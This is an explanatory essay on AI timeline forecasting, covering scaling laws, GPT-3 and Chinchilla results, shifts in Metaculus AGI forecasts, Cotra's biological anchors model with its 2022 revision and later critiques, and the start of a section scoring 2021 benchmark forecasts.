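In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a formula for how a language model's errors shrink as developers train it with more compute. A few months later, OpenAI released GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger than the largest model used to derive the formula and could do tasks it had no specific training for. Some forecasters concluded that human-level AI might need little more than bigger versions of existing models. Others thought the formula measured something much more limited than intelligence.

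### Predicting the next token

A language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris". Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. The text contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it by hand, as workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did with the images in ImageNet.

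Researchers score each prediction as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 80% scores 0.22, and 10% scores 2.30. A model's loss is its average score on text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. A loss of zero is impossible on real text, because a writer could nearly always have chosen a different word.

Some tokens are hard to predict without knowing the subject. For example, after a French sentence and the words "in English:", the best prediction is a correct translation. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues wrote that language is a natural place to study AI because people can express and check the vast majority of reasoning tasks in it.

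### The formula

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When compute was the only limit, the loss L closely followed

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute, split optimally between model size and amount of text, and C₀ is a constant of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. The value of C₀ depends on how the text is divided into tokens, so it has no deeper meaning, and it cancels out in comparisons between two compute budgets. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%.

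| Increase in compute | Fall in loss |
|---|---|
| 10× | 11% |
| 100× | 21% |
| 1,000× | 29% |
| 1,000,000× | 50% |

These are poor returns by most standards. If compute grew 5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the loss would fall by about 8% a year. But the returns were very regular. The fitted trends covered more than six orders of magnitude and showed no sign of deviating at the upper end.

The network's design hardly mattered either. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This was probably the most important finding for forecasters, because it gave them a measure of progress that a company could improve through what Armstrong and Sotala had called "grind".

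Kaplan and colleagues warned that the trend "must flatten out eventually", because the loss would otherwise approach zero. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI and its rivals built their next models roughly this way.

### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do

OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave it a passage followed by questions and let it continue the text. Its answers scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a reading test that measures how much they overlap with the correct ones. GPT-2 had not trained on any of the test's 127,000 or more examples, but it matched or beat three of four comparison systems that had trained on them.

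GPT-3 used the same basic design on a much larger scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Its main result concerned few-shot learning, in which the user writes a few solved examples of a task and then an unsolved one. The examples don't change the model's parameters. They are part of the text the model continues, and they indicate what kind of continuation the user wants.

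GPT-2 could do very little of this. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-3's average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and rose faster when the prompt included examples. On some tasks GPT-3 beat the best systems trained specifically for them, but not on SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tests, or on SQuAD2, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

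Without examples, it was often far behind. The figures below come from a later comparison in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022).

| Test | GPT-3, no examples | Best specially trained system |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical problems) | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| HellaSwag (how a described scene continues) | 78.9% | 93.9% |
| Winogrande (whom or what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2% | 91.3% |
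| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 60.5% | 91.4% |

Random guessing would get half of the BoolQ questions right, so GPT-3 had barely learned the task. It was also unreliable on factual questions. Even with 64 examples in the prompt, it correctly answered only 29.9% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google's search engine.

Using Kaplan's formula, a forecaster in January 2020 could have estimated how well a model of GPT-3's size would predict text. For GPT-3's 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the formula gives a loss of about 1.76 on text like Kaplan's, meaning the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 17%. Nobody could have worked out from that loss that GPT-3 would do well on PIQA and badly on BoolQ, or that it would learn from examples at all. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language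 Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, participants found it remarkable that such abilities emerged merely from scale.

Several participants expected still larger models to become better few-shot learners. They were right, but this isn't strong evidence for an early date for AGI, because people who expected AGI in the late 2020s and people who expected it in the 2050s could both have predicted steady improvement from larger models. The two groups disagreed about how far away AGI was, and GPT-3 was little evidence either way.

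### Chinchilla: a smaller model and more text

In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion as compute increases, contradicting the earlier advice to put most new compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2-fold. The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on different amounts of text. In one method, they fixed the compute budget, trained models of many sizes on it and found which had the lowest loss. Models below the best size couldn't learn enough from their text, and models above it used up the budget before training on enough text. The best size grew more slowly with the budget than Kaplan and colleagues had estimated.

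The disagreement came partly from the training schedule Kaplan and colleagues used. During training, developers gradually reduce the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and the loss drops as the adjustments get finer. Kaplan and colleagues scheduled these reductions the same way for all their models, whatever the amount of text. A model checked early in a long schedule was still receiving coarse adjustments, so it performed worse than it would have on a short schedule, and short training runs looked less effective than they were. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

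To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues took the compute budget of Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model, and spent it differently.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), no examples | 29.5% | 43.6% |

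Chinchilla did better on nearly everything, including the exam benchmark MMLU, and being a quarter of the size it was also much cheaper to run. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles Chinchilla's loss was only about 4% below Gopher's, yet its score on TruthfulQA was 14 points higher. On four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, it did worse. (The gain in loss may even be slightly too large, since a model that reads four times as much text is more likely to have seen the test articles.)

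Chinchilla gave forecasters reasons for both earlier and later dates. The case for earlier dates was that the leading laboratories had been wasting compute. They could now train a better model on the same chips, and if they had got such a basic choice wrong, there might be other easy improvements to find.

The argument for later dates was that developers might run out of text. With 100 times the compute, a developer needed only about 3.5 times as much text under Kaplan's rule, but 10 times as much under Hoffmann's. Under Hoffmann's rule, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, about 700 times what GPT-3 was trained on, and nobody knew whether that much good text existed. Anyone who based a forecast on model size, such as by asking when a network would have as many connections as the brain, also had to move it later, because a model as large as GPT-3 now needed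 about 12 times the compute OpenAI had used to train it.

Developers still use the rule of 20 tokens per parameter in 2026, but they often train on well over that amount. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with millions of users may prefer to train a small model on far more text than the rule recommends. Demand for text has therefore been higher than Chinchilla implied, but a shortage of text has not so far stopped growth in training compute.

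### Would scale be enough?

The strong form of the optimists' view, often called the scaling hypothesis, was that larger networks trained on more data would reach human-level ability without any fundamentally new idea. The critics thought a model trained to imitate text learns the form of language but not its meaning. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called such models "stochastic parrots". The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that fluent writing hid a lack of reliable reasoning.

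Much of this dispute was about the word "understanding", which has no scoring rule, but both sides also made testable claims. The optimists expected loss to keep falling and larger models to keep gaining abilities, and according to OpenAI's figures, both happened.

It is harder to judge whether scale alone would have been enough, because nobody ran that experiment to the end. Much of the progress since 2024 came from teaching models to reason at length, which optimists can call another way to use compute and critics can call the missing idea. Both descriptions fit the record, although the new methods did build on large models trained to predict text, which is closer to what the optimists expected.

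The critics' prediction that imitation would not lead to reasoning has held up poorly. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorised text gives little help. In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027 to be 96.5%. The critics were more accurate about reliability, since models still produce fluent falsehoods.

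Their claims about dates are still unresolved. *Timeline of AI timelines* records that Marcus challenged Elon Musk to a $100,000 bet after Musk wrote in May 2022 that AGI would arrive by 2029. In March 2023, in a reply to *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), a commenter called titotal predicted no AGI within ten years and an AI bubble within the next couple of years. Investment did grow, and was still growing in 2026, but people can usually identify a bubble only after it bursts.

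### Two questions about AGI on Metaculus

Metaculus has asked its users about AGI since 2020, which makes it one of the few places where one can watch a crowd change its mind. Its best-known question opened in January 2020 and now asks about "weakly general AI". The original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a single system that could:

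- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a test like Winogrande, where GPT-3 got 70.2%
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
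- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Metaculus opened a harder question that August, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, assemble a complicated model car when fitted with robotic hands, average 90% on MMLU with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Neither definition requires a system to hold a job.

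Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI moved much earlier in 2020. In July 2023 the forecast was January 2026, which Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) described as about 25 years earlier than the forecast of early 2020, implying that the early 2020 date was around 2051. By August 2020, soon after GPT-3's release, the date was 2032, according to a comment on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022). By October 2021 it had moved later again, to 2047. The commenter wondered whether people had been disappointed that no GPT-4 had appeared.

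In April 2022 the crowd's forecast dropped to 2036 and, within days, to 2033. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) called this the sharpest correction in the question's history and linked it to three releases: Chinchilla, Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. The newsletter doubted that these were bigger advances than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, and pointed out that the date had also been 2033 in 2020. Between August 2020 and April 2022, the forecast drifted later for more than a year and then quickly returned to about where it had started.

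Forecast dates moved earlier again in 2023. In March, shortly after GPT-4 came out, Leong reported that the crowd expected weakly general AI in a little over two years and general AI in about ten. A straight-line fit to the general-AI forecasts, posted under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, showed the expected date getting 5.5 years closer each year. If that trend continued, the expected time remaining would reach zero on 9 October 2025. Another fit posted there used only the forecasts from 2022 onwards and gave 31 October 2023. Both days passed without AGI. The exercise was a poor way to forecast AI, but it raised a fair question about the crowd, because people who expect to keep moving their date earlier should move it now.

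The fall did not continue.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) moved 16 months later in the 11 months between August 2025 and July 2026. The question's conditions are a more likely reason than slower progress, since Epoch AI and METR both measured faster progress in that period. No company makes money from having its AI play a 1980s video game, and few would publish how many SAT papers their training data contains, so a system could be impressive for years without anyone showing that it met all four requirements.

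By late October 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI had moved almost a year earlier, and the date for general AI about two years earlier. Metaculus also gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived by 23 September 2026, a date already in the past. This is possible because the rules count the day a system became public, even if the judges accept it later. Some of the remaining uncertainty is therefore about how people will apply the definition.

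In November, several prominent forecasters moved their forecasts earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* agreed with the direction but complained that many of them were only making changes they should have made months before.

### Old forecasters or new ones?

A median can move because people change their minds or because different people take part. In the month around the April 2022 drop, the number of forecasters on the weak question rose from 284 to 354. If all 70 newcomers had given very early dates and nobody else had changed their forecast, the new median would have been the date at about the 38th percentile of the old forecasts. Because the forecasts were so spread out, that could be a shift of several years. Metaculus also gives more weight to recent forecasts, so the newcomers would have counted for more than this calculation assumes.

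One reason to suspect the newcomers was a very pessimistic essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky had published early that month on LessWrong, a forum that many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read. The essay contained little new evidence about dates, but it frightened people. *Mantic Monday* raised the possibility of an information cascade, in which members of a close community adopt one another's conclusions and mistake the agreement for evidence.

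Panic among newcomers can't be the whole explanation, though. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) resolved as June 2030, so the forecasters with the best records expected an earlier date than the 2033 that the whole crowd had reached in April. But the median on the general-AI question then moved seven years later, from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, with no setback in AI to match. Because these medians can move so far for no obvious reason, a six-year fall in a single month is weaker evidence that forecasters changed their minds.

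The crowd is now much larger, with about 1,800 forecasters on the question about weakly general AI, but its answers are still inconsistent. In October 2026 it expected superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI, or around January 2030, which is ten months before its date for the first general AI. Medians of separate questions need not add up exactly. Part of the mismatch may also come, again, from who chose to answer, since only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question.

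## The biological anchors forecast of 2020 and its revisions

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, derived the date in her September 2020 forecast from a handful of stated numbers, so anyone who disagrees with a number can replace it and see how far the date moves. By contrast, when a Metaculus median moves by seven years, nobody can say which belief changed. Most of Cotra's numbers have held up well, but one was badly wrong, and her date now looks too late to most people who use this kind of model.

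Cotra forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In a podcast interview about the report, she told Daniel Filan more precisely that TAI would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

### How much compute TAI would need

Earlier forecasters had also based their predictions on comparisons with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and asked when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra thought most such dates were too early, because a computer fast enough to do what the brain does still needs the right program. Neural networks have to be trained to produce that program, so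 she estimated how much computation the training would take.

She preferred this to drawing a line through AI's past achievements, because people can't agree on what the vertical axis should measure. Someone who counts jobs might say that AI has automated 0.1% of them and has a thousand years to go, while someone who counts vision, hearing and language might think the work is nearly done.

Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated how much computation the brain does per second. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, fires about once a second, and he estimated that it does 1 to 10 FLOP of work each time. That makes about 10^15 FLOP per second for the whole brain, give or take a factor of about 100. Neurons may also do complicated computation internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to do over a thousand times as much work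 as a synapse to change the total much.

Cotra then adjusted for the difference between a brain and a machine. TAI needn't do everything a person does, which might reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten. But engineers' designs tend to be worse than nature's. For example, an eye has many more megapixels than a camera and takes less energy to make. She estimated that this would increase the computation needed by about a factor of 100, so her central guess was a model ten times the size of the brain, running at 10^16 FLOP per second.

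The next step is the cost of training it:

training compute ≈ model's FLOP per second × effective horizon length in seconds × number of data points

The effective horizon length is how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model gets feedback after every token. A program learning the video game *StarCraft* may play for ten minutes before it wins or loses, and a student may work on a problem for an hour before checking the answer. Evolution is the extreme case, because an animal lives for years before it has either reproduced or failed to. Each of these periods yields one data point, so a longer horizon means that each data point requires more computation.

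Cotra's short-horizon case used horizons between 1 and 1,000 seconds, with a logarithmic midpoint of about 32 seconds. A reader of her later post, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), cites the original report's median as 22 trillion data points. Multiplying 10^16 by 32 and by 2.2 × 10^13 gives about 7 × 10^30 FLOP, close to the 10^31 she gave Filan as the low end for models of this type.

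In all she used six anchors, or guesses at the compute TAI would need:

- The **lifetime anchor** is the computation a brain does in growing up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so the total is 10^24 FLOP.
- The **three neural network anchors** use the formula above with short, medium and long horizons, from seconds to years. They run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.
- The **genome anchor** is the cost of training a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Such a model would specify how a baby learns, and would then have to do the learning.
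- The **evolution anchor** is all the computation done by the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries since the first animals with neurons. Nearly all of it took place in tiny worms.

The estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude. Cotra combined them into one probability distribution by giving each a weight, which she called the most subjective part of the exercise. Using equal weights or only the neural network anchors hardly changed the median, but it did change the probability of TAI within five or ten years. In the end she gave less weight to the lifetime and genome anchors, because machines had always needed longer than people to learn a task and nobody had had much success with two-stage training. She also reduced the probability that TAI was already cheap, reasoning that somebody would have built it if it cost a million dollars.

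### From compute to a date

For each future year, Cotra multiplied three forecasts: the most anyone would spend on a training run, the FLOP that a dollar would buy, and the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. The chance of TAI by that year is roughly the share of the distribution below the product. She also left a 20% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would not work with any realistic amount of compute.

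A rough reconstruction shows how this leads to 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Alexander, 2026), the newsletter writer Scott Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and Cotra's typical requirement at twelve orders of magnitude, from about 10^23 to 10^35 FLOP. She expected a dollar to buy twice as much compute every two and a half years, and efficiency to double at about the same rate. Over 30 years:

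- cheaper chips give 12 doublings, or 10^3.6
- better algorithms give another 12 doublings, or 10^3.6
- bigger budgets give 10^4.6, if the largest run goes from GPT-3's estimated $4.6 million to $200 billion, the 1% of American GDP in Carey's calculation

Together that is 10^11.8, nearly the whole gap. Cotra's full model gave a median of about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036.

The 15% figure mattered more to Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether TAI within 10 to 20 years was plausible enough to plan for. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had put the chance by 2036 at 10% or more. Cotra told Filan that if she had found no plausible route within 30 years, the organisation would have put more into long-term investments, such as work with high school students, and less into existing AI researchers. A 15% chance was therefore enough for Open Philanthropy to keep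 treating AI risk as urgent, even though the median forecast was three decades away.

The biological anchors model estimates when somebody could afford the training run, which isn't quite when transformative AI would arrive. A lack of data or suitable training tasks could delay its arrival. A group of specialised AI systems might also transform the economy before any single system could.

### The 2022 revision

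Two years later Cotra published new probabilities.

| Chance of TAI | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 35% | – | 2036 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Her chance for 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and she worked out how much evidence that implies. Bayes' rule says that new odds equal old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

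(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 0.54 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 3

So she judged what she had seen or thought of since 2020 to be about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The same calculation for 2050, where she went from 50% to 60%, gives a ratio of only 1.5. She hadn't simply moved her whole curve ten years earlier. Her probability for the years up to 2036 rose by 20 points, half of which came from 2036–2050 and half from "later or never".

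She listed seven reasons for earlier dates, roughly in order of importance:

1. **A lower bar.** In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, scientific research above all. Now she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research. If people needed ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI developers made the field ten times faster, it would take one.
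2. **Shorter horizons.** She had expected TAI to need the ability to learn hard new skills as quickly as people do, which might take long-horizon training. AI research seemed possible without it. There is a vast amount of code to learn from, and code records most of the reasoning that went into it.
3. **A separate anchor for language models.** Their horizon is about one second, well below the 32 in her short-horizon case, and she now put real weight on the idea that a brain-sized model trained for about that cost would be enough.
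4. **Investment.** She had extended the trends in chips and algorithms as fixed lines. If early products made money, firms would pay for more research, and AI would do some of it.
5. **No wall.** Deep learning had continued to improve with scale. She had already given this an 80% chance, so it moved her only a little.
6. **Surprises.** Scores on some benchmarks, notably in mathematics, rose faster than forecasters had predicted.
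7. **A correction.** She had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or nearly ten. At her own rate of improvement, that is worth eight years of falling prices.

Cotra also gave two reasons for later dates. The Chinchilla results implied that a model the size of her anchors would need more data than she had assumed. She was also surprised that companies hadn't made more money from language models. She had expected assistants that could write emails or do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. She considered both reasons much weaker than her reasons for earlier dates, and the commercial one stopped applying when ChatGPT came out a few months later.

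One reader disputed Cotra's first reason, arguing that much of the best recent progress had come from simple methods and enormous amounts of compute, so removing the human researchers would not remove the main limit. The disagreement is still unresolved. METR's finding that Anthropic's use of AI explained most of a 1.9-fold speed-up gives Cotra's view some support, but that speed-up is far short of tenfold.

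A reader plotted the numbers from Cotra's update and found that the yearly chance of TAI dipped between 2026 and 2030, which he thought unjustified, and fell from nearly 4% to 1% after 2040. Cotra defended the second drop, replying that spending on training was rising fast from a low base and that such a boom can't continue for decades unless it produces TAI. That explains why the chance should fall at some point, but justifying such a sharp fall in 2040 would require knowing when the boom will end.

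### Davidson's model and the report card

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, turned her point about investment into a full model. It simulates an economy in which firms fund chip research, software research and larger training runs. In the model, AI takes over some of that research before it can do everything, which speeds up the remaining progress.

The speed of AI takeoff depends on the gap between useful AI and fully capable AI. Davidson's best guess in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. His range runs from ten times to a billion times. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's account of the model, shows how loosely the evidence constrains this estimate. If less able people can do about 20% of jobs,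 the gap may be under tenfold, since their brains aren't much smaller than anyone else's. But GPT-4 used about 100 times as much effective compute as GPT-3 without coming near the whole range of human work, so the gap could well be larger than 100-fold.

According to Alexander, the feedback moved the median forecast ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043. His 2053 is a slightly different reading of the result that Cotra rounds to 2050. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements of what had happened since 2020. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year, according to Alexander's summary of the comparison.

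Crox's report card appears to be *Takeoff speeds update*. It matches Alexander's description but gives a wider difference, with growth of about 12-fold a year compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's interactive model. The table shows how many years each rate would take to close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, calculated as 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth).

| Growth in effective compute | Source | Years needed | Date, from 2020 |
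|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (assumed) | *Takeoff speeds update* | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6× (assumed) | Alexander | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7× (measured) | Alexander | 12 | 2032 |
| 12× (measured) | *Takeoff speeds update* | 11 | 2031 |

The two accounts differ by eight years on what the old assumptions imply, but by only about one year on what the measurements imply. Growth of 3.6-fold a year could not have lasted 22 years, because with chips and algorithms improving at Cotra's rates, the largest training run would have cost roughly $30 trillion by the end. She expected spending to slow long before that, which helps explain why her median was later than 2042.

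Most of the error came from algorithms. Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and chip prices, which is impressive for forecasts made before the data-centre boom. But Cotra had efficiency growing about 1.3-fold a year, while Alexander gives 3-fold as the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for about three quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7. (The rest is mainly longer training runs, which neither of them had included.)

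Cotra's main source was the OpenAI study that found a 44-fold efficiency gain on AlexNet's task, a doubling every 16 months. She lengthened the doubling time to two and a half years because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark like ImageNet but not on TAI, which nobody had built. The adjustment was reasonable, and her estimate of progress would have been too slow even without it. A 16-month doubling gives total growth of about 4.7-fold a year and a forecast date of 2038. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy target with little left to gain, while methods for the largest models improved much faster. This fits well with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that gains depend on scale.

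Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", less than on any other part of the model. A reader of her 2022 update asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, because Jaime Sevilla, lead author of the three-eras paper, now thought it was doubling every year. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter still, and the three listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* range from six to eight months.

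Alexander's conclusion that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project" is a little too simple, because two changes moved the forecast. He writes that Epoch AI's numbers bring Davidson's model to 2030, but in *Takeoff speeds update* they only bring full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from a lower compute requirement. *Takeoff speeds update* estimates that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, 100% automation requires about a million times as much effective compute as 1% automation, so full automation would take about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, compared with 10^36 in the original model.

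With both changes, the model gives late 2028. The 2.5% is close to a guess, as the post more or less says, and it accounts for about half of the shift in the forecast. The post's central scenario, which also allows for slower growth in spending and research, gives 2027 or 2028. The 2030 figure is a mean across scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035. In the most aggressive scenario, the whole economy is automated in 2026, which has not happened.

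### The objections, six years on

By 2021, almost all the criticism Cotra had received was about which anchor to believe. The lifetime anchor has since been tested. Grok 4's training used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times that anchor, and the economy isn't doubling every two and a half years. The people who told Cotra that the lifetime anchor would be enough were wrong, at least with the methods found so far, and she was right to give it less weight.

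If efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to one of about 10^29 FLOP in 2020. At 10.7-fold annual growth, the largest run would by this measure pass 10^31 FLOP, the low end of the neural network anchors, in about mid-2027, which would be the next test of the forecast.

Alexander thinks the evidence has already ruled out the anchor based on seconds. He cites METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Systems can now do tasks that take people hours, but they aren't AGI, so a horizon of seconds can't be enough.

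But Cotra's horizon and METR's are different quantities. Cotra's is how long a model acts in training before it gets feedback, while METR's is how long a task the finished model can do. Language models get most of their training one token at a time and can still finish work that would take a person hours. If anything, that suggests short-horizon training goes further than Cotra expected in 2020, which was her second reason for revising the forecast.

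Alexander finds that using only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast date, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. He can't tell whether that was good design or luck.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. By Alexander's account, he didn't trust the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 with any amount of effort, but engineers could by 1920, and a trend in some input would not have captured that change. Alexander replies that progress in AI has been fairly smooth, with no such break, and that the largest surprise, the reasoning models of 2024, was too small to count as one.

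That reply is mostly right about compute but doesn't adequately account for reasoning models. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen much faster since about the time these models appeared, without a matching jump in training compute. Cotra's model had no term for the compute a system uses while answering.

Yudkowsky's second argument has held up better. He thought TAI would come before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed early or the many people looking for a better approach would find one. So far the first has happened. He deserves some credit for predicting an earlier date, but his argument gives little guidance on what that date would be because it covers both possibilities.

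The blogger nostalgebraist made the more technical complaint that, beneath its detail, the model just assumes Moore's law will continue. If chips keep getting cheaper for enough decades, even re-running evolution becomes affordable. Alexander found this objection hard to follow, since every forecast rests on background assumptions. He also thinks AGI will arrive before Moore's law fails.

The reconstruction above suggests that nostalgebraist's objection has merit for late dates. If chips did not get cheaper, bigger budgets and better algorithms would close only about eight of the twelve orders of magnitude by 2050. The objection is weak for early dates, because spending has grown far faster than chips have improved. His brief remark that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers turned out to be the more important criticism.

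Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised how Cotra handled uncertainty. She used a wide distribution for the compute TAI would need, but single values for the rates at which compute prices fell and algorithms improved. He thought this made the model overconfident. With two more years of data than she had, he also guessed that algorithms would improve faster. If the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency alone is changed from two and a half years to the eight months that Epoch AI later estimated for language models, the gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in 13 years instead of 22. A distribution over that rate would have put more probability on the early 2030s, where Cotra had less than 10%. This objection has held up best of those made at the time, and it would have been easy to act on.

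Some forecasters thought Cotra's forecast was too early. In 2022, superforecasters, generalists with strong records on earlier questions, forecast some of the same inputs in a tournament called the XPT. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their median answers into her model and got a median date of about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow and chip prices to fall more slowly than she did. Since then, spending on the largest training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year, and Cotra's model needed a correction toward earlier dates instead.

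Her forecast also left out politics. She said that she hadn't modelled outside events that might halt AI research, and a reader of her update thought this might be the largest omission. He pointed out that governments restrict nuclear power and human cloning, and that chip factories are expensive and hard to hide. If regulation delayed TAI by 20 years, every forecast that assumed no delay would look bad. Another reader doubted that governments would act in time. Since her model leaves this question open, her dates are better read as conditional on nobody stopping the research.

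Newer models keep most of Cotra's structure but no longer use the human brain to estimate how much compute advanced AI requires. The AI Futures team, which publishes regular forecasts, uses the performance of existing AI to estimate how much effective compute a milestone requires. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The team's earlier forecasts used time horizons as evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) also uses AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The new evidence made the team's forecast dates only slightly earlier.

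Now that there are AI systems worth measuring, their performance is a better starting point for a forecast than a count of synapses. But forecasters still have to judge what level of performance is enough. The team has guessed that AI will begin to improve itself seriously at a time horizon between a few weeks and a few months, which is the kind of judgement Cotra had turned to biology to avoid.

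## Benchmark forecasts scored: MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad

Nobody can fully score Cotra's forecast until transformative AI arrives or her dates pass without it, but forecasts of benchmark results can be scored much sooner. From 2021 on, several groups of forecasters gave probabilities for the scores AI would reach by a given day, and others later checked them. AI improved faster than most of the forecasters expected on mathematics and exam questions, but more slowly on a few other measures.

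### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best published score on four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025:

- MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, in which the program must produce the answer itself instead of choosing from a list. Steinhardt's own group had released it.
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in specialised subjects, from high school to professional level.
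- Something Something v2, a test of recognising what happens in short videos.
- Adversarial CIFAR-10, a test of recognising small pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to fool the program.

Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Each entered a probability distribution, and Hypermind combined these into one.

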